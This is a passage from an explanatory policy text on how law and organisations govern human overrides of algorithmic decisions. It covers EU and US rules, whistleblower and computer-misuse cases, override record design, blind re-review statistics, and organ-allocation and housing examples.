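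Since January 2024, American rules have required private Medicare insurers to decide whether care is medically necessary by looking at the individual patient's history, doctors' recommendations and clinical notes. A physician or another suitably qualified professional must review the case before the insurer refuses care on medical grounds. In guidance issued that February, the agency that runs Medicare told insurers that they could use an algorithm to predict how long a patient would stay in a nursing home, but could not stop paying because of the prediction alone.

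That guidance closely matches what naviHealth's former employees said had happened, but it covers only the final decision. A case manager still has no right to override the prediction, and an insurer can comply even if its case managers are afraid to ask for more days.

The main document for US federal agencies is M-25-21, an April 2025 memorandum from the White House budget office. It applies to "high-impact" AI, meaning systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions with a legal or similarly significant effect. Agencies must test such a system before using it, train its operators, provide suitable human oversight and, where appropriate, give people affected by a decision a way to appeal. Unlike Article 14, the memorandum doesn't spell out a power to reverse each result, and a senior official can waive its requirements in writing. It doesn't bind private companies or state and county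 bodies, so it doesn't cover the Kentucky courts or the child-protection teams in Colorado and Pennsylvania.

### What must organisations record?

Article 12 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their life. The logs are meant to help people spot risks and monitor how the system runs. Organisations using the system must keep any logs they control for at least six months.

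Article 12 contains no general duty to record that a person overrode a result, or why. Only remote identification systems must log who checked the match. The benefits office could perhaps comply with a log of scores, times and system errors that omitted its caseworkers' reasons. The six-month minimum for keeping logs is also a short time in which to learn whether an override was right. The federal probation study followed people for two years to see whether the police arrested them again. An office that deleted its logs after six months would have nothing to compare with what happened later.

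European banking law is much more demanding. Banks can, with their supervisors' permission, use their own statistical models to sort borrowers into grades by how likely they are to default. The grades help determine how much capital a bank must hold, meaning money from shareholders that can absorb losses. An analyst who moves a company into a safer grade saves the bank money, so regulators want to know whether she had a good reason.

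Article 172(3) of the EU's Capital Requirements Regulation requires a bank to write down in advance when human judgement may override the "inputs or outputs" of the grading process, and who may approve an override. The bank must document each override and "note down the personnel responsible". It must also analyse how the overridden loans perform, including those that a particular person overrode. A Q&A published by the EBA, the EU's banking authority, quotes the article in full.

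The word "inputs" covers changes that the benefits office would never count as overrides, such as a lowered income figure. Better Regulation's *Human judgement in the application of risk parameters* (2017) reproduces the EBA guideline, which distinguishes changes to the grading process's inputs from changes to its outputs and counts both as overrides. A bank analyst who thinks a company's sales figure is out of date can replace it openly, with approval. If she replaces it without telling anyone, she has broken a record-keeping rule, and an investigator can establish that without knowing her motive.

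Suppose analysts move 500 companies from a grade in which 4 percent default each year to one in which 1 percent do. About 20 of the companies will default that year if the analysts had no useful information, and about 5 if the new grade is right. If 8 default, that would suggest the analysts picked out safer companies but were a little too generous.

The bank can make this comparison because it usually learns what happened to a company, whatever its grade. It may still miss some outcomes, because an analyst's downgrade can lead it to refuse the loan. A downgrade might also raise the interest rate and push a struggling company into the default that the analyst predicted.

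Analysing each person's overrides is the most unusual part of Article 172(3), and the hardest to do well. Suppose an analyst has moved 20 companies from a grade with a 4 percent annual default rate to one with a 1 percent rate. The chance that none of them will default in the first year is 44 percent if her judgement was worthless and 82 percent if it was excellent. Excellent judgement makes a year without defaults less than twice as likely, so a sensible manager would wait for several years of results before rewarding or retraining her.

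Banks must also act on what they find. Under the EBA's *Guidelines on PD estimation, LGD estimation and treatment defaulted exposures*, a bank should compare how well its model performs before and after overrides. If the overrides have made the predictions significantly worse, it should make sure that staff apply them correctly. If the number of overrides is high, it should take steps to improve the model, according to the guidelines' wording as reproduced in the Open Risk Manual's *Human Judgement*. A bank with both problems should do both.

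Overrides also affect the default rate that a bank assigns to each grade. If 1 percent of the 2,000 companies that the model put in a grade default, and so do 1.6 percent of the 500 that analysts moved there, the true rate for the grade is 1.12 percent. A bank that ignored the overrides would use 1 percent and hold too little capital.

One bank asked the EBA how it could do this with a new model. Its analysts had overridden the old model for reasons the new one might already take into account, and nobody could determine afterwards how they would have overridden the new one. The EBA replied that banks should generally rely on the grades that staff had assigned, overrides included. Where those grades were missing or no longer suitable, the bank should make an adjustment and add a margin for the uncertainty. This gives banks a financial reason to keep good records of overrides, because gaps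 can force them to hold more capital.

The United States has moved in the other direction. In 1997 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued *Credit Scoring Models*. It told banks to review the performance of overrides and listed "excessive overrides" among the bad practices that examiners had seen. American Banker's *OCC Bulletin Cautions Bankers About Applying Credit Scoring Models* quoted a warning that frequent overrides could lead a bank to treat applicants unequally.

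In joint guidance, the OCC (2011) and the Federal Reserve said that banks should document overrides, evaluate the reasons for them and track how they turned out. The regulators thought that a high override rate, or overrides that consistently improved the model's results, were often a sign that the model needed revision.

On 17 April 2026 the regulators replaced that guidance, and the new text doesn't mention overrides. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) still calls for "effective challenge", which means criticism of a model by independent experts with enough influence to get it changed. It also recommends comparing a model's output with real results and listening to the people who use the model. The guidance no longer calls for tracking overrides, though a bank could easily decide that sound practice includes it.

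The new guidance isn't enforceable either. Examiners won't criticise a bank just for departing from it, though they can still act if poor control of models leads to unsafe practices or breaches of the law. It doesn't cover generative AI, which could write a loan officer a recommendation in prose. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) promised a request for information about banks' use of such AI, but also withdrew the 1997 bulletin. Until new rules follow, US banks have less official advice on overriding a chatbot's recommendation than they had in 1997 on overriding a points table.

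Outside banking, the duty to record an override often comes from an employer's own procedures. In California, the San Luis Obispo County Probation Department's *Probation Department Policy/Procedure Manual* requires a supervisor who approves a change to a risk score to choose the type of change from a menu and write down the factors that support the change. Studies of probation overrides depend on records like these, but a county can rewrite its manual far more easily than a bank can avoid its duty under Article 172(3).

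### Whom does the law protect or punish?

Whistleblower laws protect people who report wrongdoing, and many protect them even if they turn out to be wrong. To be protected under the EU's Directive 2019/1937, someone who reports a breach of EU law must have had "reasonable grounds to believe" that the information was true when she reported it, and must have used one of the routes the directive allows. According to the directive's introduction, her motives should be irrelevant.

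British law is similar. Under the Employment Rights Act 1996, a worker must reasonably believe that a disclosure is in the public interest and tends to show a crime, a breach of a legal duty, a danger to health or one of several other kinds of wrong. In *Babula v Waltham Forest College* (2007), a lecturer had reported a predecessor who divided his class by religion and told some students that he wished for a terrorist attack on London. The lecturer thought this was the crime of inciting racial hatred. The college argued that no such crime had taken place, since inciting religious hatred wasn't yet an offence. The Court of Appeal held that the law protected the lecturer if his belief was reasonable, even if it was wrong.

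This test suits disputes about AI, because staff can rarely see enough of a system to be sure they are right. Suppose the caseworker reports that 40 percent of flagged claims from shared housing are honest, and that the office is therefore breaking the law. She doesn't lose her protection just because the engineers show that her sample was unrepresentative. But a tribunal would look at how she arrived at the figure. If a colleague had already shown her the flaw in her sample and she had ignored it, her belief might be sincere but not reasonable.

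She also has to disclose information. British courts require enough specific facts to show the kind of wrongdoing she alleges. The error rates she reports for the model might meet that test, but saying "the model is a disgrace" would not. A British whistleblower no longer loses her protection for acting in bad faith, although a tribunal can cut her compensation by up to a quarter. The caseworker who wanted overtime and criticised the model for selfish reasons could therefore still win his case.

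If a caseworker pays a flagged claim and her employer disciplines her for it, whistleblower law may not help her unless she also reported what was wrong, because an override doesn't usually count as a disclosure. Some laws do protect a refusal to act. US law, for example, protects federal employees who refuse an order that would require them to break a law, rule or regulation. That would help an employee whose manager told her to suspend benefits unlawfully, but not one who only thought the threshold for flagging fraud was too low.

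Tampering is even harder to bring within these laws. In *Bolton School v Evans* (2006), a teacher thought his school's new computer network was insecure. He broke into it to prove the point and told the school what he had found. The school gave him a warning. He resigned and claimed it had punished him for whistleblowing. The Court of Appeal ruled against him because the school had disciplined him for the break-in, not for what he reported. An engineer who secretly deletes a data field would have a weaker claim, because the teacher was open about what he had done.

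She might also have committed a crime. Section 3 of Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes it an offence to do something to a computer that you know you have no authority to do, if you intend to impair a program or the reliability of data, or are reckless about doing so. A prosecutor would have to prove that the engineer didn't have permission, that she knew she didn't, and that she meant to impair the program or took that risk. She could argue that removing an unfair field improved the model, but the prosecutor wouldn't have to prove that the field was fair or that she was malicious.

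The analyst who secretly raises the threshold may have committed no computer offence if he had authority to set it. The caseworker who accepts every flag in the hope of discrediting the system has also used the computer as the office permits. Both are saboteurs as this reference uses the word, and their employer could dismiss them, but a prosecutor would need to find some other offence.

An employee with wide access to a computer system can still be convicted of damaging it. Michael Thomas looked after the computers at an American software company. In 2011, after the company dismissed a colleague, he deleted more than 600 files, disabled the backups and resigned. Prosecutors charged him under a federal law against intentionally damaging a computer without authorisation. He argued that deleting files was part of his job, but an appeals court upheld his conviction in 2017 because his permission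 to delete files for maintenance did not cover this damage.

Sincerity matters more when the offence requires dishonesty, as fraud does in England. Suppose a caseworker records a claimant's income as 900 pounds when his payslip shows 1,200. A court would first ask what she believed. If she thought the payslip was out of date and 900 was correct, she was probably not dishonest. If she knew 900 was false but thought the rules were cruel, the court would ask whether ordinary decent people would consider her conduct dishonest, whatever her own moral standards.

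Offences called sabotage usually concern national security. The British offence, created in 2023, requires a link to a foreign power and a purpose that the person knows or ought to know is prejudicial to the country's safety or interests. The main American offences require an intent to harm national defence. An office worker who spoils an AI project because she fears for her job clearly commits none of these offences.

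### Is opposition to AI a protected belief?

In Britain, an employee who objects to AI on principle might try discrimination law instead. The Equality Act 2010 protects philosophical as well as religious beliefs. In *Grainger v Nicholson* (2009), an employment appeal tribunal accepted that a belief in man-made climate change could qualify, and set out a test that tribunals still use. The person must genuinely hold the belief, and it must be more than an opinion based on the information now available. It must also concern a weighty aspect of human life, be serious and coherent, and be worthy of respect in a democratic society.

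An employee who believes that only a human being may judge another human being has a fair argument under this test. Her belief concerns something important, and it wouldn't change if the models improved. An employer could reply that "opposition to AI" covers too many different things to be coherent, from worries about electricity use to dislike of chatbots. An employee who uses a navigation app and an email filter would also have to explain which uses of AI her belief rules out.

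A caseworker who thinks the model gives bad results for shared housing would probably lose a discrimination claim. In *McClintock v Department of Constitutional Affairs* (2007), a magistrate didn't want to place children with same-sex couples because, he said, there was too little evidence about how the children fared. The tribunal treated this as an opinion that further evidence might change, not a protected belief. Discrimination law therefore gives less help to objectors who are open to persuasion, though whistleblower law may protect the caseworker if she reports her evidence.

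Even an employee with a protected belief can't necessarily refuse to use AI. Lillian Ladele, a registrar in London, refused for religious reasons to conduct civil partnerships for same-sex couples. The Court of Appeal held in 2009 that her council could require her to do so, since it wanted all its registrars to serve everyone equally. An employer could likewise argue that it wants its staff to treat all claimants equally. But refusing to look at a score doesn't discriminate against members of the public, as Ladele's refusal did. If colleagues could easily take over the flagged claims, a tribunal might well expect the employer to let them.

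### Can people do the job the law gives them?

Ben Green, a researcher on technology and public policy, argues that laws like Article 14 rely on oversight that people mostly can't provide. For *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he compared 41 policies on governments' use of algorithms with research on how people use them. Some of the policies banned fully automated decisions, some insisted that staff keep their discretion, and some required the human contribution to be meaningful. He concluded from the research that people often fail to tell an algorithm's good advice from its bad advice, so they accept bad advice and reject good advice.

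Green thinks such policies can be harmful as well as ineffective. An agency can buy a flawed system, assign a caseworker to oversee it and assure the public that a human is in charge. When the system makes a mistake, the agency and the supplier can blame the caseworker. Green wants the agency to show beforehand that it should use an algorithm for the decision at all, and that its proposed oversight works in practice. The public could then review the evidence and reject the plan.

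The poor results of the bail judges and probation officers support his argument, as does the complaint that naviHealth physicians overlooked what case managers had told them. *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, similarly criticises Article 14 for relying on human oversight without evidence that it works.

Defenders of the Act can answer the charge that it relies on human oversight alone by pointing to its other safeguards. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) lists these, including risk management, data quality, accuracy and cybersecurity. IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* also notes that oversight isn't meant to deal with every risk. Neither point shows that overseers will catch what the other safeguards miss.

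A better reply is that staff can be useful without outperforming the system on average. The hotline workers in Allegheny County sent many children for investigation despite wrongly low scores, and a caseworker who learns that the database has merged two claimants can correct the error at once. Removing the power to override would also prevent these corrections. Green could accept this and still ask for proof that staff in a particular office make such corrections often enough to outweigh their bad overrides.

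People also want someone who can hear their case and answer for the decision, whether or not that makes decisions more accurate on average. This is a good reason to have an official who can approve a flagged claim. The reason is much weaker if she has 100 flagged claims to get through and a manager who reprimands her for overriding the flags, because the claimant then gets little more than the appearance of a hearing.

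Under Green's proposal, an agency waiting for proof would keep deciding cases in the old way, and unaided staff may make worse decisions than staff with an imperfect score. In Allegheny County, workers investigated more of the reports that warranted investigation after a flawed score was introduced. Agencies would need a way to run a limited trial before they had the evidence to justify full use.

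Article 172(3) shows that the law can require evidence about the people who override a model as well as about the model itself. The AI Act requires an organisation to choose competent overseers and give them authority, but it has no similar requirement to measure whether their overrides make decisions better or worse.

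## How can overrides be made visible and reviewed?

A reviewer can judge an override fairly only if the organisation has kept the original assessment, the evidence staff had and the reason they gave at the time. The reviewer also needs a sample of accepted recommendations, because accepting a bad assessment is also a mistake. Many organisations rely on a supervisor's signature or a limit on the override rate, but neither is enough alone. In Nebraska, where supervisors must approve every override of a juvenile detention score, staff still overrode 40 percent of recommendations.

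### What the record should hold

Suppose a caseworker in the benefits office opens a claim with a fraud score of 0.90. She finds a payslip that arrived after the model ran, phones the employer and pays the claim. The record of her override should include the score, the payslip, the phone call and her decision to pay.

| Item | Example | What a reviewer can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| AI assessment and model version | Score 0.90, threshold 0.75, version 4.2 | Reproduce the score, even after engineers have retrained the model |
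| Information she saw | The model's inputs, the claim form, a payslip received on 3 March | Find faulty inputs, and ignore evidence that arrived after the decision |
| Decision | Claim paid in full | Compare it with a second reader's decision |
| Reason | Code: "new evidence of income". Note: "employer confirmed 12 hours a week by phone" | Call the employer |
| Time | Claim opened 10:04, note written 10:21, claim paid 10:22 | Confirm that she gave her reason before she knew how the case would turn out |
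| People | Her name, and the approver's if there was one | Ask them questions, and look for patterns |

The software can fill in everything except the reason. It can also store the same items for accepted flags with almost no extra work for staff.

Ohio's child-protection record system has several of these features. According to Ohio SACWIS's *Policy Override (family assessment) screen*, staff can see the calculated risk scores but can't change them. A worker who overrides a family's risk level to "intensive" must tick a reason and explain it in a text field. She can edit the entry until someone approves the assessment, and then it locks. The lock stops anyone from rewriting the explanation after a child has been hurt. A nervous supervisor could still ask for a reason that is easier to defend before signing, so a better system would also keep earlier drafts.

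### When reason codes become routine

Reason codes let an analyst count how often staff override the model for each reason. If caseworkers at the benefits office attribute 300 of their 2,000 monthly overrides to payslips that arrived after the model had run, the office could run the model later. But a caseworker who overrides ten flags a month soon learns which code nobody questions, and she may choose it every time.

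Nebraska's early figures show how little a reason code can reveal about an override. Between September 2013 and August 2014 the state detained 1,191 young people, 578 of whom had scores that recommended release. Voices for Children, an advocacy group, reports that officers gave "other" as the reason for 65.8 percent of the overrides to detention, most often adding a note that the child might run away. The tool already gives points for missed court dates, so a separate code for that worry would have let analysts check whether officers were counting it twice.

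The Annie E. Casey Foundation's *Juvenile Detention Risk Assessment* (2006), a guide from an American charity that helps counties detain fewer children, recommends much more specific reasons for overrides. For example, "minor threatens to harm others if released" is better than "danger to others". It also suggests separate boxes for parents whom staff can't find, parents who can't come immediately and parents who refuse to take the child. If a county finds that most parents can't come immediately, it can start telephoning them sooner. No list covers every case, so the form still needs a line for "other", and somebody has to read what staff write there.

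A short note with a fact that someone can check is harder to fill in mindlessly. Suppose reviewers check 40 of the office's 2,000 notes each month, or 2 percent. A caseworker who invents a phone call in one note a month would probably go undetected for years. If she invents one in all ten of her monthly notes, reviewers have about an 18 percent chance each month of picking at least one, and would probably catch her within half a year. The checks therefore deter frequent invention better than occasional invention.

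### When should a second person approve?

The Annie E. Casey Foundation wants a supervisor to sign every override. OC Probation's *Custody Intake Risk Assessment Instrument* (2022), from Orange County, California, is stricter. It lets only supervisors and managers override the juvenile custody score, and tells intake officers to trust the result and ask for guidance when they have questions. This probably makes decisions more consistent, but the person who decides may never have met the child.

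Requiring a supervisor's approval doesn't necessarily make overrides rare. Hotline workers in Allegheny County needed approval to override a "mandatory screen-in" label, yet the county's *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019) found that staff followed only 61 percent of these labels between December 2016 and November 2018. Some of the labels came from faulty data, and supervisors may have been right to approve many of the overrides, but the rate alone can't show whether they were.

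In Nebraska, probation officers use a points table to score each young person the police want to detain. *Nebraska Detention Risk Assessment Instrument (RAI) Validation Study* (Hamilton, Hobbs and colleagues, 2025) examined 5,604 of these screenings from 2019 to 2024. Officers moved 33 percent of cases to a more restrictive level than the tool recommended and 7 percent to a less restrictive one. Another calculation in the study puts the total override rate at 32 percent. The study cites a recommended maximum of 10 percent. Override rates ranged from 13 percent in one district to 67 percent in another, although every district had the same approval rule.

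Interviews suggest why supervisors' signatures made so little difference. Some judges expected officers to detain anyone with a warrant, whatever the score. Shelters had no beds. Some parents were the victims of the alleged offence, and runaways from other states needed somewhere to wait until their parents arrived. A supervisor who has to deal with the same judge and full shelter will usually sign. Many of these overrides weren't disagreements with the score, so a good form would have separate codes for "the assessment is wrong" and "we can't carry out the recommendation".

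Approval also takes time. If a supervisor in the benefits office spent ten minutes on each of 2,000 overrides a month, the work would take 333 hours, enough for two full-time staff. A supervisor with less time would start signing without reading. If only 200 overrides a month involve scores above 0.95, the office could require approval for those alone, which would take about 33 hours. Caseworkers also need the strongest evidence in those cases.

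If only overrides require a signature, accepting a flag is easier than overriding it. The office could balance this by also requiring a signature for some suspensions, such as those that would leave a family with children with no income.

When delay is dangerous, staff should act first and explain afterwards. A doctor treating an unconscious patient can't wait for permission to open a restricted medical record. Many hospitals let her open it immediately if she enters a reason, and privacy staff check the access later. This is often called "breaking the glass". The check can't undo an intrusion, but it discourages staff from looking up a neighbour out of curiosity.

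Hospitals have a similar problem with prescribing software, which warns doctors about allergies and risky drug combinations but usually lets them dismiss the warnings. A dismissal may be justified, for instance if the patient has taken both drugs safely for years. A pharmacist who reviews dismissed warnings can catch a harmful prescription in time to change it, and identify warnings that are wrong so often that the hospital should remove them. Reviewing every dismissal would take too long, but the pharmacist could review all dismissals of the most serious warnings and a sample of the rest. A later fall in dismissals wouldn't prove that patients were safer, because doctors might have started obeying bad warnings too.

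### Blind re-review

In a blind re-review, a second person decides the same case without knowing what the first person decided. If the second reader in the benefits office knew that a colleague had paid the claim, she might agree out of politeness. She also shouldn't know whether the claim later proved false, because that could cause outcome bias.

The reader needs the caseworker's evidence. A phone call to an employer may leave no trace except the caseworker's note, and a reader who doesn't see the note is judging the claim on different evidence. But a note such as "employer confirmed the hours, so I paid" would reveal the decision, so the office should use a form that asks only for facts. It should also collect these notes for a random selection of accepted flags, because otherwise the presence of a note would reveal an override. The office can test the blinding by asking readers to guess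 the first decision. If they guess right much more often than chance, the notes are revealing it.

A more important reason to include accepted flags in the sample is that reviewing only overrides could miss most of the disagreements. Suppose second readers disagree with 30 percent of overrides but only 5 percent of suspensions. Because the office accepts nine times as many flags as it overrides, that would be 600 disputed overrides a month and 900 disputed suspensions. If only overrides were reviewed, caseworkers would also learn that they could avoid scrutiny by suspending everyone.

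The office could reread a random sample of 400 suspensions instead of all 18,000. This would estimate the 5 percent figure with a standard error (the typical size of a chance error) of 1.1 percentage points, so the office could be fairly confident that readers would dispute between about 500 and 1,300 suspensions a month.

Two readers can agree and both be wrong. The federal probation officers who raised risk levels for drug use, for example, might well have agreed with one another. To find out who is right, the office has to fully investigate a random sample of the claims it paid and those it suspended. This also solves part of the missing-outcomes problem.

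### How many cases does a fair review need?

Suppose second readers normally agree with 70 percent of overrides. If a reviewer samples *n* overrides by one caseworker, the standard error of her agreement rate is:

√(0.7 × 0.3 ÷ *n*)

For 30 overrides, about three months' work, the standard error is 8.4 percentage points. A caseworker whose readers agreed with only 40 percent of her overrides would be 30 points below the normal 70 percent, or 3.6 standard errors. Chance would almost never produce a gap that large. A 10-point shortfall is only 1.2 standard errors, and about one in six ordinary caseworkers would do that badly or worse by chance.

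If the office tested all 200 caseworkers and questioned anyone more than two standard errors below 70 percent, it would flag about 5 by chance even if they were all equally good. The test would catch about nine in ten caseworkers whose true agreement rate was 40 percent, but fewer than one in five whose true rate was 60 percent. The reviewer would need 84 overrides per caseworker, or more than eight months' work, for a 10-point shortfall to equal two standard errors.

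A flag should therefore lead to a second test on a fresh sample. Only about one in 2,000 ordinary caseworkers would fail both tests by chance. Someone who handles unusually difficult claims might still fail both, so reviewers should compare her with colleagues who handle similar claims.

### Limits on the override rate

The Annie E. Casey Foundation advises juvenile detention centres to detain no more than 15 to 20 percent of the young people whose scores qualify them for release or an alternative such as home confinement. It treats a rate above 25 percent as a sign that the system needs immediate repair, although centres that have just adopted a scoring tool often exceed 50 percent.

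This limit applies only to overrides that lead to detention, because the foundation wants to prevent unnecessary detention. In the benefits office, every override helps a claimant, so a similar limit would lead to more suspensions.

The guide warns centres not to divide by the total number of referrals, because this makes the override rate look too low. In Nebraska, according to Hamilton and colleagues, officers recommended detention for 1,067 of the 3,508 young people whom the tool rated low or moderate risk. That is 30 percent, well above the warning level. Dividing the same overrides by all 5,604 screenings gives 19 percent, which looks acceptable. A centre can also hide overrides by not counting a night in a cell as detention, so the guide tells each centre to define when detention begins.

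Staff who face a limit on overrides can change the score instead. Many detention tools let officers add points for aggravating circumstances, and the foundation notes that this tends to reduce overrides. One Nebraska officer criticised an "other" category as too subjective because officers can use it to add a point for almost any reason. Another said that police officers sometimes asked how they could change a citation to get a different result. Neither change would appear in the override rate. Santa Clara County in California caps point adjustments at three in either direction.

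A limit can also block good overrides. Suppose the benefits office allows each caseworker 10 overrides per 100 flags, and one month 16 of a caseworker's 100 flagged claimants have convincing new evidence. She would have to suspend six people whom she has good reason to pay. A colleague with only four such claimants could use his spare overrides on weak cases without anyone noticing.

An organisation should check that its tool works before it limits overrides. Among young people whom Nebraska released within 72 hours, the state's tool predicted missing court with an AUC of 0.43 and a new case with an AUC of 0.47, both slightly worse than chance (0.5). Forcing officers to follow those scores more often would have made their decisions more uniform, but there was no reason to expect the decisions to be better.

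Hamilton and colleagues nonetheless infer that officers made the tool's poor predictions slightly worse. They found that its scores predicted a little better when officers had asked for an override (0.52 and 0.53) than when they hadn't (0.40 and 0.44). This is weak evidence because it measures how well the tool ranked young people within each group and doesn't test whether the officers' own choices predicted better or worse than the tool. The comparison also leaves out many of the young people officers wanted to detain, because they were locked up.

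The foundation reports that several centres reduced their override rates by recording specific reasons for overrides, monitoring who made them and why, and requiring approval. But it says that centres rarely formally studied whether their tools predicted well. Lower override rates mean that staff followed the tools more often, which helps young people only if the tools predict well.

### Skipped patients in organ allocation

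American organ allocation has had to deal with overrides on a national scale. When a donor dies, fixed national rules rank the compatible patients, and a regional procurement organisation offers them the kidney in order. The ranking doesn't come from an AI model, but staff who skip patients face the same questions as staff who override an AI.

Procurement organisations have a serious reason to skip patients on the waiting list, since kidneys deteriorate while transplant centres decide whether to accept them. Nearly 30 percent of the kidneys recovered in 2023 were never transplanted, according to *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (Pollack, Daillak and colleagues, 2026). AOPO, the procurement organisations' association, defends skipping as a way to rescue organs that would otherwise go unused. But the patients who lose their turn may never learn of it, and researchers have found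 social and economic differences between those who receive kidneys out of order and other recipients.

A conference study of liver transplants, summarised by ConsultantLive, found that procurement organisations' rates of out-of-sequence allocation ranged from 3.5 to 40.2 percent, and that 15 of the 57 organisations accounted for half of all cases. Part of the gap may arise because some regions recover more livers that are hard to place. A blind re-review of similar livers from different regions would help to show how much of the gap this explains.

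The federal agency responsible, HRSA (2025), issued a directive about these allocations on 21 February 2025. According to the national transplant network's reply (OPTN, 2025), the network had to provide, among other things, clearer policies and definitions and a plan to make its members comply.

Reason codes can hide overrides when staff are able to choose "other". In May, HRSA (2025) observed that the proportion of organs skipped under an "Other, specify" code had risen substantially since 2021, and cited a paper on how free-text entries concealed kidneys allocated out of order. HRSA's *Staying Compliant* now lists code 799, one of these "other" codes, among those used to identify such allocations. This makes it harder to hide a skipped patient, although it may also count some entries that staff made for unrelated reasons.

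The network objected that some of the counted allocations were consistent with policy. In June, HRSA (2025) replied that this was no problem for a measure based on the codes staff enter. That is reasonable if reviewers use the count only to decide where to look, but it would be unfair to treat each counted case as a violation. The agency also took a narrower view of what staff may do. Its department's lawyers had concluded that the rule on avoiding wasted organs doesn't authorise offers out of sequence.

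On 27 August the agency launched a tool to track these allocations, according to Health Law Weekly's *HRSA Unveils Surveillance Tool to Track Out-of-Sequence Organ Transplants* (2025). Becker's Hospital Review's *HHS reforms organ procurement* describes a public dashboard of cases in which patients were skipped contrary to policy, and an anonymous channel for safety complaints. Publicity may well reduce skipping. But if staff follow the list until more kidneys spoil, the dashboard will show fewer skipped patients even though patients are losing transplants, so it should be read alongside the number of unused organs.

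Pollack and colleagues suggest a way to tell hard-to-place kidneys from easy ones, using past records to estimate *p*, the probability that a patient among the first 100 offers will accept the kidney. They count the harm of keeping a hard-to-place kidney on the list as 1 and the harm of needlessly skipping patients as 0.5. The expected harm is then 1 − *p* from following the list and 0.5 × *p* from skipping, so skipping is better when *p* is below two-thirds. When *p* is 0.4, the expected harms are 0.6 and 0.2, so staff should consider skipping. When *p* is 0.9, they are 0.1 and 0.45, so staff should follow the list.

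Their system settled 93.5 percent of 21,574 test kidneys with rules that a person can read. It set aside the other 6.5 percent because its models' predictions conflicted or were too uncertain. If staff recorded such an estimate each time they skipped a patient, reviewers could start with kidneys that had looked easy to place. But the system has been tested only on past records, and the harm of 0.5 is a value judgement that patients might dispute. The researchers removed donors whose records contained codes for out-of-sequence allocation, so any cases recorded only in free text could have remained in their data.

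### Discretion budgets

Some organisations can allow only a few overrides. A caseworker who gives one homeless family a place in scarce long-term housing can't give that place to another. *Budgeting Discretion* (Pokharel, Das and Fowler, 2026) models how she should ration such overrides.

In their model, two households compete for one place in each period. The standing rule gives it to the needier household, but the other might benefit more. The caseworker can override the rule up to *K* times over *T* periods. Half the time, the needier household also benefits more, so an override would gain nothing. Otherwise, she has to decide whether the gain is worth using an override she might need later.

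Let V(*t*, *k*) be the total benefit she can expect with *t* periods and *k* overrides left. She should override now only if the gain is at least:

V(*t* − 1, *k*) − V(*t* − 1, *k* − 1)

This is the value of carrying one more override into the remaining periods. If she has two periods and one override left, it equals her expected gain from an override in the last period, counting the gain as zero when an override wouldn't help.

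Suppose half of all cases offer no gain and the other half offer a gain of 2.4. The average is 1.2, so she should use her override on the first case that offers any gain. Now suppose half offer nothing, 49 percent offer a gain of 1, and 1 percent offer a gain of 71, perhaps because the family is in immediate danger. The average is still 1.2, but she should now ignore a gain of 1 and save her override in case a family in danger comes next.

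Pokharel and colleagues prove that the best override rate depends on the shape of the distribution of gains, not their size. If every gain were ten times as large, saving an override would also be worth ten times as much, so the person deciding whether to override would make the same choices. She should wait if rare cases matter enormously, but override earlier and more routinely if the gains are all fairly similar.

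The researchers compared the model with records of homeless services in St. Louis from 2008 to 2014, where caseworkers chose between emergency shelter and the scarcer transitional housing. The caseworkers had no algorithm to override, so the researchers reconstructed their usual rule by training a small decision tree on 34 facts about each household. An "override" in this study is a departure from that reconstructed rule, and some departures may just be errors in the reconstruction.

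Caseworkers responded to vacancies in transitional housing. When exits from it in the previous week were one standard deviation (4.4 exits) higher, the odds that caseworkers would send a household to a shelter instead of the transitional housing it would normally get were 19 percent lower. The odds of moving a household up from shelter to transitional housing were 10 percent higher, but that result was not statistically significant at the usual level. The odds of any override were 24 percent higher on Mondays than from Tuesday to Friday, and 41 percent lower in December than in October, when the federal financial year starts.

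The model predicts that caseworkers will use overrides early when gains are fairly similar. But the researchers point out that families who waited over the weekend might be in worse shape by Monday, and that staffing and intake schedules could also explain the pattern. Caseworkers would respond to vacancies even if they had never thought about saving overrides. The data fit the model but give little reason to prefer it to simpler explanations.

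The model is useful for housing, where places are limited. In the benefits office, paying one honest claimant leaves no less for the next, so a fixed monthly limit on overrides would create a needless shortage. A caseworker who used her last override on the 20th would have to suspend an obviously honest claimant on the 21st. A colleague with overrides left on the last day of the month would lose nothing by using them on trivial cases. To restrain heavy users, the office could keep allowing overrides but require a second opinion after a certain number.

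### More latitude for staff with good records

About 10 percent of the bail judges in the mid-Atlantic city beat the algorithm, so a single limit on overrides restrains the best decision-makers along with the worst. Article 172(3) already requires European banks to analyse each staff member's overrides. An organisation with similar records could let reliable staff override without approval and ask others for stronger evidence when they override.

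An office that relaxes its rules for caseworkers with high agreement rates would have to allow for luck. Suppose caseworkers' true agreement rates vary around 70 percent with a standard deviation of 5 points, and one caseworker scores 87 percent on a sample of 30 cases. Most of her lead is probably chance, because the sampling error is larger than the real differences between caseworkers. The best estimate of her true rate is about 74 or 75 percent, so the office should wait for more cases, relax its rules gradually and keep sampling her work.

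Agreement with colleagues is also a poor test of exceptional judgement. A caseworker who sees what everyone else misses will have a low agreement rate. If full investigations of disputed claims keep showing that she was right, the office should give her more latitude and find out what she is noticing. It should also test her skill separately for different kinds of claim, since someone good at reading payslips may know little about shared housing.

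### Keeping review apart from discipline

Caseworkers who know that someone may reread their decisions will probably be more careful. They may also become more timid and suspend claims the office would want them to pay, even if the office has never punished anyone. Some may write bland notes that nobody could use against them, which would make the review less useful.

The office can reduce the fear by separating the people who review decisions from those who set pay or impose discipline. Reviewers could discuss individual results with the caseworker and a trainer, and give managers only team figures. They don't need her keystrokes or the length of her breaks to judge whether a payslip justified a payment. The office should tell staff exactly what it records and who can see it. It shouldn't promise complete secrecy, because a court can demand such records, as one did in the Lokken lawsuit.

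Hamilton and colleagues favour more accountability, writing that staff use tools more, and more accurately, when managers hold them responsible for scoring accuracy and limit overrides. That is a good argument for checking how officers fill in the form, because questions such as whether a young person missed court last year have definite answers. It is a weaker argument for punishing overrides, because two careful people can reach different decisions from the same facts.

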